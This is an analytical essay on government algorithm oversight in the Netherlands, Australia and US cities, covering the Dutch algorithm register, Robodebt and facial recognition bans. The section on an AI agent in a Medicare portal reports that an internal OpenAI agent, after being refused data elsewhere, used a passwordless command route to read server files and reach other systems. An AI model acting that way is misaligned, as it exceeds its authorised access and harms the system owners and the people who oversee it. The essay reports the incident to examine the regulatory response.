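The court's reasoning could still apply if a Dutch agency used such a model to flag possible fraud. The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and it could have proved this by disclosing the tree. An agency that used a language model could disclose the instructions and records it gave the model, but it could not reliably explain how the model used them to produce a warning about a particular resident. It would probably need independent tests to show that the warnings were accurate and fair. Only the agency would have to meet that standard, because Article 8 claims of this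 kind are brought against the state, not the company that built the model.

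## The Dutch algorithm watchdog and register

In early 2023 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a department to coordinate oversight of algorithms. The department is the strongest candidate so far for oversight capacity that grew out of a scandal, because it began with police software and welfare fraud scores and now also tests chatbots and studies AI agents.

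The dates support a link with the childcare benefits scandal. The coalition parties promised an algorithm watchdog in December 2021, eleven months after the cabinet resigned and almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the decision. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, a master's thesis from an internship at the AP, Segeren (2024) traces the department and the national algorithm register to risks exposed by cases such as SyRI, the childcare scandal and the student grant profiles. The timing fits SyRI and the childcare scandal, but the student grant case came too late to be a cause, since the minister stopped that system only in June 2023.

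### A department without formal powers

Dutch supervision mostly works by sector. The central bank, for example, checks whether banks manage the risk of discrimination when they monitor payments. Each supervisor knows its own field well, but all of them can miss a problem that affects banks, police forces and benefit offices. The Dutch Data Protection Authority has a department whose job is to find such problems, bring supervisors together and help develop common guidance, according to the department's first report, *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023). The department publishes a report about every six months.

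The government set aside €1 million for this work in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. If each employee costs €120,000 including overheads, €3.6 million pays for 30 people. AISI's forerunner started in 2023 with £100 million.

Segeren concluded in 2024 that the department had no formal powers and relied entirely on informal methods. This is credible because Segeren had worked there. Other parts of the AP have formal powers to enforce privacy law and had already fined the tax authority twice. But the department keeps its work separate from theirs, and its first report expressly avoids judging whether the systems it describes break privacy law.

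The department's work on police software shows what it can do without the power to compel. The Dutch police use the Crime Anticipation System, which divides the country into squares 125 metres wide and predicts the chance that someone will report a crime in each. The department pointed out that people in some neighbourhoods report crime more readily than in others, and that police patrols may themselves change how much people report. It recommended that the police publish the system's variables and keep the list up to date, but could not require it. The police have since entered the system in the national register, though other bodies had also criticised the system, so the department was not solely responsible.

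### The algorithm register

The Dutch register opened in December 2022. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025 and about 120 in June 2023. Government bodies had classified 41 as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful algorithms" and the rest as other algorithms.

The Algorithm Register's "impactful" category is broad. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. Another concerns trading data from the banks that distribute Dutch government bonds, and its impact assessment field is blank.

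Outside checks suggest that a lot is missing from the register. In December 2024, the Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* called the government's promise of a complete register by 2025 unattainable. The foundation, which campaigns for open government, found that public bodies looked to one another for leadership and treated transparency as a risk.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, compared the register with the systems that ministries listed to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The ministries listed 370 systems, but the register contained only 199 entries from ministries and their agencies in July 2025 and 232 by late November. Even if all 232 were also on the ministries' list, 138 listed systems were missing from the register. The number missing may be higher, because the register can also include simple formulas that fall outside the AI Act.

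The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the department's sixth report, cites these figures and criticises what public bodies choose to register. Almost 20% of the entries they added or changed in the second half of 2025 concerned secure email or removing names from documents. Only 15% concerned the core work of municipalities in welfare and care. The department made a similar complaint in 2023, when the register included a tool for adding document numbers to decisions. The 2026 report also notes some progress, since the register now covers a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend.

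Coverage also varies from place to place. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions by June 2026, but almost 150 of the 342 municipalities had published none, including cities as large as Maastricht and Zwolle. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published any. Some small municipalities may use few algorithms that matter, but this is unlikely to be true of a city.

The most likely reason is that registration is still largely voluntary. The Dutch government announced in 2022 that it would make registration compulsory but had not done so by early 2026. In Britain, central departments registered all their known tools only after the government required it. The Dutch register has more than ten times as many entries as the British one, partly because it includes municipalities, but nobody knows how complete it is.

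The register can at best show where public bodies use general-purpose models, and only if systems are labelled accurately. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports the AP's finding that organisations often describe AI systems as mere algorithms, which matters because the AI Act's duties apply only to AI.

### The human rights assessment

Utrecht University developed the Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, for the interior ministry in 2021. It lists questions for a team to discuss before adopting an algorithm. The team explains why it wants the algorithm, then examines the data and method, then decides how officials will use the results. Finally, it identifies the fundamental rights at stake and asks whether the aim justifies any interference with them.

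Such questions could have exposed the flaw in the childcare benefit model. Someone at the tax authority would have had to write down why a parent's nationality was a reason for closer checks, and whether another indicator would work as well. But the assessment takes a lot of time, and in 2023 the department advised public bodies to reserve it for their most important algorithms.

It also depends on people recognising the rights involved. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop and use high-risk AI, and the AP summarises the results in its sixth report. The interviewees knew about privacy and discrimination but much less about other rights. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and none of the law enforcement bodies mentioned the presumption of innocence.

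From December 2027, the AI Act will require certain organisations to do a similar test before they use a high-risk system, as Monterie (2026) explains in *AP waarschuwt*. Dutch bodies that have practised with the IAMA should find this easier. A benefits office that built a fraud detector on a language model would probably have to do the test, so experience with the IAMA could help with some uses of general-purpose models. But the test, like the IAMA, covers only the organisation's own use of the model.

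### From fraud scores to chatbots

The AP's publications show how far its attention has moved.

| Published | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Predictive policing, payment monitoring, municipal welfare fraud scores |
| Summer 2024 | AI and public information, democratic control of AI, profiling |
| Autumn 2025 | Chatbots as voting advisers |
| February 2026 | Recruitment software, AI agents, risks to whole systems such as finance |
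| July 2026 | Phishing and data breaches |
| October 2026 | Algorithms and AI at debt collectors |

The department's first report, in 2023, discussed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, as well as fake news and the market power of large technology companies. But the department was wary of the AI experts who had called for a six-month pause in development, and wrote that such concerns "can also distract from the actual issues facing society today". Its examples of those issues came from police, banks and welfare offices.

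The change was visible by the third report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), which had one chapter on AI's effect on public information and another on profiling. By February 2026 the department was devoting a chapter to systemic risks, meaning failures that spread through connected systems and are hard to reverse. The department named autonomous AI agents as a possible cause and recommended stress tests to find weaknesses before they do damage.

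The department's most original work on general-purpose models is a test of four well-known chatbots before the 2025 parliamentary election. It used the policy statements from two established Dutch voting guides to build voter profiles that matched the positions of different parties. It then gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked each chatbot for the voter's top three parties, and checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on.

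The chatbots exaggerated the divisions in Dutch politics. They sent most left-wing progressive profiles to the alliance of GroenLinks and PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to the PVV, a far-right party. They almost never recommended centre parties, even for profiles based on those parties' own positions.

Like a bias audit, the method feeds a system cases with a known right answer and looks for a pattern in the errors. Its weakness is that real voters seldom agree with one party on everything, and few would give a chatbot a complete list of their views. The test therefore shows that the advice was distorted, but not how many people followed it or changed their vote. Several companies had earlier claimed to prevent their chatbots from giving voting advice. The department found that these safeguards often failed, but it could only urge the companies to act and warn the public.

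The AP turned next to agents, warning in early 2026 about the security risks of systems such as OpenClaw, which can act on a user's behalf in other programs. The government cited the warning in an answer to parliamentary questions, published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. Members also ask the government to respond to the department's reports, but the responses can be slow. The interior ministry did not respond to the February 2025 report until August, in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

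The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP)'s work on cyberattacks owes little to the scandal. It draws on data breach reports, which privacy law already required organisations to file before the cabinet resigned. In its yearly report on these breaches, *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026), the AP argued that AI makes phishing more dangerous because criminals can use stolen personal details to write convincing messages. Reports of criminals taking over an account rose from 607 in 2024 to 1,742 in 2025, according to NL Times' *AI increases the dangers of phishing and cyberattacks, says Dutch data authority* (2026), but these figures do not show how many takeovers involved AI.

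The department itself meets the standard for carry-over because the government created and funded it in response to harm from official algorithms, and it now tests general-purpose models. Its tests are modest. It examined the chatbots after their release, as any member of the public could, without access to their internals. Its sixth report compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using scores from public leaderboards. The department has shown that it can find distorted advice in a chatbot, but not that it could run hacking tests like AISI's.

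### What is left for a national regulator

The AI Act gives the powers over developers of general-purpose models to the European Commission, so more staff would not remove the main limit on the AP's role. The AP cannot order OpenAI to hand over a model for evaluation or to withdraw one from the market. It already works with the Commission's AI Office on guidance, and it can pass on what it finds.

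A Dutch case against Meta shows how this kind of division works in practice. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, argued under the EU's Digital Services Act that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to choose a timeline not based on profiling. Neither the AP nor the Dutch consumer regulator had jurisdiction, because Meta has its European base in Ireland and the Commission shares supervision of the largest platforms with the Irish regulator. Bits of Freedom sued in a Dutch court instead and won. The judge gave Meta two weeks to change its apps or face penalties of up to €5 million. Meta later obtained an extension to the end of 2025.

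A campaign group thus achieved what neither Dutch regulator could order. The AI Act is also an EU regulation, so a similar suit against a model developer is conceivable. Claimants would first have to find a provision in the Act that gives them an enforceable right.

National regulators have a larger role in how organisations use AI. Glacis' *The EU AI Act in the Netherlands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance services, describes the draft law that the Dutch government put out for consultation in April 2026, which would divide the work among ten authorities. The AP would lead on banned practices, transparency and most high-risk uses, and would coordinate the system with the digital infrastructure inspectorate. A hospital or municipality that built a high-risk tool on a general-purpose model could therefore face an AP inspection, but the model's developer would not.

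The department has grown more worried about the delay. An earlier edition of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* rated the rules and powers for supervising AI systems as "on course". By summer 2025 the department thought they needed attention, and by February 2026 it rated progress as insufficient. Without the Dutch law, it also could not start the test facility where AI companies are supposed to get help with the rules.

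### Unfinished work inside the government

Government algorithms still need a lot of the AP's attention. The tax authority uses more than a hundred models to select tax returns and other cases for checks, and the AP has supervised it more intensively since 2024. In 2025 the AP found that the tax authority had based many of its selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded the reasons for them. Only a small share of the models had a privacy assessment, and for some, nobody knew whether a human was involved in the decision.

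In November 2026, nearly six years after a cabinet resigned over the tax authority's treatment of parents, the AP concluded that the authority was failing on ten of the twelve points checked, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026). The tax authority could not show meaningful human involvement in decisions that used algorithms, and it was doing too little to prevent discrimination when it selected cases automatically.

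People who receive such decisions may not know how to object. In a survey for the AP, nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention when a system makes an important decision about them, as PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports.

Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom think the AP has relied too long on persuasion. In their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), they told its new chair that the time for raising awareness was over, because organisations know their legal duties and refuse to change. The tax authority is good evidence for this view, because after fines, a parliamentary inquiry and years of close supervision, ignorance no longer plausibly explains its failure to change. A department that can only advise is of limited use against such an organisation,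 and the AP's enforcement powers matter more.

The intelligence services have a separate supervisor, the CTIVD, which checks whether they act lawfully. The CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), published in September, reports that the civilian and military services are adopting AI and automated data analysis faster than they are introducing rules and safeguards. Neither service has central direction or a full overview of its systems. The study was exploratory and did not investigate particular abuses, but the CTIVD had already warned in 2020 that the services were struggling to turn law and policy into daily practice. The services are now to report their progress to the CTIVD, in a form the two sides have yet to agree on.

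### Money and the new chair

The AP's workload is growing while its budget shrinks. It received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about privacy violations in 2025, 75% more than the year before (Monterie, 2026, *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). It already struggles to handle complaints on time.

*Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the budget the government presented in September gives the whole AP €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. The cut is smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but the budget is due to fall to €49.4 million by 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million.

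A regulator has a stake in how its own needs are estimated, and the AP does much more than oversee algorithms. Still, its budget is clearly shrinking. By 2030 it will be 18% below its 2026 level even before inflation, and the yearly cut of €10.5 million will be almost three times what the government set aside for the algorithm department. The cuts do not have to fall on that department, but in February 2026 the AP still had no funding to prepare that year for supervising the AI Act, or to carry out the supervision in later years. It complained that the government was paying for a national "AI factory" to support innovation while neglecting the oversight that should accompany it.

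The new chair, Geert Potjewijd, took over in the summer of 2026. As a lawyer at De Brauw, he had defended Meta, TikTok, Uber and Booking.com in European court cases. Bits of Freedom and other privacy groups argued that this work damaged the credibility an AP chair needs. Others thought the experience made him well qualified. His predecessor, Aleid Wolfsen, was a former mayor of Utrecht who came to the job with little knowledge of privacy law.

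Potjewijd has defended technology companies, so he knows how they contest a regulator's decisions. That could help the AP, which campaigners accuse of enforcing too little. But the AP has little power to give orders to the companies that build frontier models, so much of its influence on them depends on whether the public trusts its warnings. Potjewijd could protect that trust by staying out of cases that involve his former clients.

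## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the 2026 Medicare breach

Robodebt's software was simpler than the Dutch childcare model and used no machine learning, but the scheme billed far more people. Centrelink, which pays most Australian benefits, ran it from 2016 to find claimants who had understated their income.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australians on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and Centrelink cut that fortnight's payment if they had earned too much. The tax office usually held only a yearly total from each employer. Robodebt divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

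Suppose Liam earns $26,000 from July to December and claims nothing. He then loses his job and lives on benefits from January to June. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100. (All sums are in Australian dollars.)

| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit Liam received | $0 | $550 |
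| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on that income | None claimed | $100 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850. Liam reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

For someone like him, who had no income while claiming, the false debt under these rules is:

debt = n × 0.5 × (Y/26 − 100)

Here n is the number of fortnights on benefits and Y is the year's income. The formula holds until the debt reaches the full benefit paid. The debt grows with Y, so a person who found a better job after leaving benefits would get a larger bill for the same honest claim.

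A Centrelink officer could have asked Liam's employer for his payslips. Under Robodebt, Liam had to get them himself, perhaps years later, and Centrelink used his average income for the year if he did not reply. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, explains that this was unlawful because Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid someone in a particular fortnight before demanding money back, and a yearly average cannot establish that. The department had used averages before, but the legal problem was relying on them as the only evidence.

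### The court cases

Figures in the Australian Government's response to the later inquiry add up to about 1.15 million reviews, most of them after early 2017, though not every review produced a debt. In Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2) in 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

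Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging as early as 2017. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal them or change its practice. Claimants who won escaped their debts, but the scheme continued for everyone else.

A Federal Court test case began in early 2019, but the government cancelled the claimant's debt before a judge could rule. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt of the next claimant, Deanna Amato, was invalid, and the court made orders declaring so. Both sides had agreed to the orders, so the court did not have to write a full judgment. The orders were still more useful than the British visa settlement because they made public what was wrong with the demand, and the same flaw affected every debt based on averaging alone.

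The government promised refunds in May 2020 and settled a class action that November. Most of the $1.8 billion usually given for that settlement was debts the government cancelled or repaid. The new money was $112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, after evidence from a public inquiry helped the claimants reopen the case.

### What the Royal Commission proposed

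That inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Most of its 57 recommendations concern the treatment of claimants, legal advice and the conduct of public servants, and two directly concern automation.

Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, checking their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

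The Royal Commission also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on benefits, and that the government bring back the Administrative Review Council, which had advised on how the state makes decisions. These changes could matter as much as an algorithm audit, because tribunal members had understood Robodebt's simple formula, but nobody had to change the policy in response to their findings.

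The government accepted both automation recommendations. This committed it to little, because each of them only asked it to "consider" something.

### What became of the proposals

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal framework for automation | In development, with no government bill |
| Body to monitor and audit it | Not established |
| Administrative Review Council | Restored by a 2024 law |
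| Plain explanation of automated decisions | Partly covered by a privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026 |

The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both automation recommendations as "ongoing". A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and received just over 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 the government assigned the attorney-general to develop a framework. The Netherlands, by contrast, had its algorithm department running two years after the cabinet resigned.

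Under a 2024 privacy reform, organisations will have to describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). This duty will apply almost everywhere and could cover a decision that an agency makes with a language model. But a privacy policy can explain averaging in general terms without helping Liam see that his own bill is wrong.

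Departments have also changed how they prepare legislation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, requires express legislative authority for any system that makes an administrative decision under an Act. Officials must consult the Attorney-General's Department first. The requirement for express authority addresses Robodebt's legal flaw, because Centrelink would have had to ask Parliament for permission to use averages as proof, but Parliament could still authorise a bad system.

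In November 2025, the government began using software to decide how much aged care support older people could get, based on information collected by human assessors, who could not override the result. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, some people whose health had declined asked for reassessment and got a lower level of support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The number of requests alone does not show how often the software was wrong, because people also contest correct decisions. But little more than two years after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the government had introduced a system that prevented trained staff from correcting results they could see were wrong.

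The government later allowed corrections when a result was "clearly incorrect". Meanwhile, its bill to reform disability support would let software make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. The drafting rule does not prevent this, because the bill itself provides the authority.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require disclosure, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says the bill would carry out both recommendations on automation. Chaney told Parliament that the government had implemented neither. The bill has not come to a vote, according to the parliamentary tracker OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

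Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. Her wider consultation drew on about 760 constituents in one electorate, and people who answer a politician's survey on this subject probably care about it more than most. The information commissioner's evidence is stronger. Her office searched the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. None had published its policy on how it used the technology. With so little disclosed, an auditor would first have to find out which automated systems there were to audit.

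### Guardrails, then an institute

Australia's plans to regulate powerful AI developed separately. In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for both high-risk uses of AI and the most capable general-purpose models. A law based on this proposal could have applied the same set of duties to a benefits system and a frontier model.

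The government never introduced it. In July 2025 the medicines regulator, the TGA, still described the guardrails as "proposed" in *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. The National AI Plan, published that December, left them out. Australian Mining Review reported the critics' view in its headline, *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. In April 2026 the Australian Government confirmed in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

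The plan's main new safety body was the Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. According to the department's *Keep Australians safe*, the institute monitors and tests AI models and shares what it learns with ministers and regulators. The regulators remain responsible for acting on the risks. The government announced $29.9 million for the institute, far less than its British counterpart started with. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for about 30 people for four years, with nothing left for computing.

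In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) criticised the plan as little more than a single bullet point on safety and noted that the government had also scrapped its proposed advisory body of AI experts. The criticism is fair with respect to legal powers, since the institute had none over companies.

Policy was changing before ministers knew about the Medicare breach. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced an AI office in his department and an end to the case-by-case approach. That month's safety priorities included both the framework for automated decisions and a demand that technology companies design safety into their products. This was the closest the two efforts had come to each other, but the attorney-general was leading the framework and the industry department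 had the institute. The shared announcement did not give either of them the other's staff or powers.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

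The agent found that it could send commands to the server without a password, through the page the public used to request statistics. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent also accessed three other systems.

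The portal belonged to Services Australia, which also runs Centrelink and had sent out the Robodebt bills. In the 2026 breach, someone else's software harmed the agency.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
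| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news had not reached the prime minister's office |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an inbox that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September.

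A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been given 15 days from 12 August to report, as California allows for critical safety incidents, Australia would have known by 27 August, still more than two months after the breach. Shortening the longest part of the delay would require companies to monitor their agents while they run. The government was responsible for the last nine days, which no duty on OpenAI would have shortened.

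### Which rules applied

No Australian law specifically required an AI developer to report such an incident. The national data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds personal information to report breaches likely to cause serious harm. In this case Services Australia held the information, and apparently no personal information was taken. Proposed powers would let the agency make outside organisations disclose breaches quickly, but the proposal concerns stolen government identifiers, so it would not have covered this case either.

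Criminal law was difficult to apply because the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI wanted a report on medical spending, and it is hard to show that anyone there intended unauthorised access. Several Australian AI experts called for prosecution anyway. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

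The bodies that responded to the Medicare breach came from cyber security and AI policy, and none of them grew out of Robodebt. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, advises on defending government networks. The government created the post of National Cyber Security Coordinator in 2023, after criminals stole millions of customers' records from the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank.

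The Royal Commission's two automation proposals would not have changed this, even if they had been carried out. An audit body would have examined decisions that Australian agencies made with software, and OpenAI's agent made no decisions about anyone's benefits. At most, the body would have employed technical auditors whom the AI Safety Institute could have borrowed.

### The promised regulator

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published its *Terms of Reference* for a quick review of reporting duties, criminal offences and communication between agencies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but at first withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

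PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government because agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious hackers but not for recognising something new, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. It recommends building AI oversight on Australia's existing cooperation with industry in cyber security. It also suggests protecting companies that report incidents, with rules similar to the "limited use" rules that already restrict what the government may do with information from victims of cyberattacks. This protection would build on the response to hacking scandals, not to Robodebt.

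Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, manage serious risks and let the AI Safety Institute independently evaluate their models. That would give the Australian institute the access to models that its British counterpart still has to negotiate, if the penalties were large enough to make a company based in San Francisco comply. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubted that fines could be large enough and wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable.

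Officials are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Prosecutors would have to show that a company's model had engaged in harmful conduct and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. They would not need to show that an employee intended a break-in. Whether OpenAI would have been liable in June would depend on what steps a court thought reasonable for an agent that was supposed to be doing research.

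The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked a more immediate question about the people who would test the models: "Where are those people in the plan?" The government has promised the institute a much larger role, and its original funding of $29.9 million was modest even for the smaller role.

None of this is law yet, and the government intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that the legislation might include mandatory reporting. Albanese's promise of mandatory protections goes further than the review, which recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting (recommendation 3). In 2023 the Royal Commission likewise recommended that the government "consider" rules for automated decisions, and the government accepted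 that recommendation too.

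## American facial recognition bans, failed benefit systems and state AI laws

Michigan was averaging claimants' earnings and accusing them of fraud three years before Robodebt began. But the response that spread in the United States was to ban a different technology, facial recognition. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police and other departments from using it, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had restricted its use.

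### What San Francisco banned

The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition, or any information obtained from it. The rule on information stops police from getting around the ban by asking a neighbouring force to run a search. A department that receives a match without asking for one must log it. Departments may own phones and other products with built-in facial recognition if they cannot delete the feature and do not use it.

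San Francisco's ban does not apply to shops or landlords. It is also unclear how far it binds the district attorney and the sheriff, because state law limits a city's control over both. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit of the ordinance by the San Francisco Controller's Office, gives facial recognition software as an example of the surveillance technology at both offices.

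The police gave up little at the time. They had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

The ban was part of a longer ordinance that also governs other surveillance technology, such as licence-plate readers and drones. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, wrote the ordinance, and civil rights groups backed it. For these other tools, a department must describe the tool's effect on residents and get the board to approve a policy for its use.

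### Why governments narrowed the bans

| Place | Original rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban on city use, 2019 | Exemption for police drones in vehicle pursuits, 2024 |
| California | Ban on use with police body cameras, 2019 | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| Vermont | Near-total ban on police use | Exception for child sex crimes, 2021 |
| New Orleans | Ban on city use, 2020 | Police use allowed for violent crimes, 2022 |
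| Virginia | Ban on local police use, 2021 | Replaced by accuracy rules, 2022 |

Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, attributed the reversals to rising crime, heavier lobbying and better software. Homicide reports in New Orleans were 67% higher over two years than over the previous two, and the police chief said officers needed the technology to solve them. The increase explains why the council changed its mind, but it is not evidence that facial recognition solves homicides.

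The argument about accuracy was stronger, though the evidence conflicted. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, had found significant progress across the industry, and the Department of Homeland Security found little variation by skin tone. A third agency reported that major tools were more likely to fail to match African Americans than other people, but would not give details of its tests.

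Virginia used this research in its new law. Police there may use a product that has scored at least 98% in one NIST test, with minimal variation across demographic groups. They may not use it for live surveillance, and a match alone cannot justify a warrant. Virginia's ban had required no testing, so repealing it increased demand for testing. However, a good score in a federal laboratory does not guarantee good results from blurred doorbell video. Washington State requires agencies to test the software in the conditions in which they will use it.

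New Orleans banned facial recognition a month after reporters found that police had used it despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). The council voted 4–2 to relax the ban in July 2022 (Police Magazine, 2022). That same year Project NOLA, a private non-profit, began running live facial recognition on its own cameras. It sent alerts to police officers until their chief paused them in April 2025 (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). The network had more than 200 cameras, according to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025).

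Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the alerts violated the city's ordinance, which did not allow live facial recognition by a third party. Project NOLA's director said he had been open about it from the start. The alerts ran for about three years, and the police checked whether they were legal only after the Washington Post asked about them.

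San Francisco voters loosened the city's facial recognition ban in March 2024, when 60% backed Proposition E. The measure exempted police drones from the ordinance that contains the ban, so officers may use facial recognition on video from a drone chasing a car.

Opinion can also move the other way. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove its licence-plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights after several members changed their positions, according to Hindmon and Rusch (2026) in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

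### Whether a ban builds expertise

A city needs little expertise to ban a product, since inspectors only have to recognise it. San Francisco's process for approving other products should have required much more expertise, because somebody has to judge whether a policy protects residents.

The police had told the board in 2019 that their department alone would need two to four more employees to comply. The city provided no new money and assigned one full-time person to run the whole ordinance. That person had to put a device that anonymously counts people in a park through the same process as an aerial drone.

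The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026) lists 141 technologies, of which 93 had an approved policy by March 2026. Another 37 had been in use since before the ordinance and still had none, and 26 of those belonged to the police. Many of the approved entries were security cameras or software for following social media. A library's people counters had also been approved, but phone-cracking tools at the police department were still waiting for approval.

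Peskin, who has since left office, said of the board's record on surveillance technology, "We approved over 100", and added that it had rejected none, according to American Community Media's *Sanctuary or Surveillance?*. The votes may still have been useful, because staff may have improved a policy before it reached the board, or a department may have dropped a tool it could not defend. But the board never had to explain why a tool was unacceptable, and a regulator of frontier models would need to make that judgement.

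The inventory did reveal one new technology, "Video Analytics with AI", which the police were piloting in March 2026. Under Proposition E, they can use a new tool for a year before proposing a policy, and can then continue unless the board votes against it.

In San Jose, by contrast, the privacy office sorts proposals by risk, approves harmless ones quickly and sends the most intrusive to the city council. It has also checked access logs to see whether police followed the rules for licence-plate readers. At the time of San Francisco's audit, San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time.

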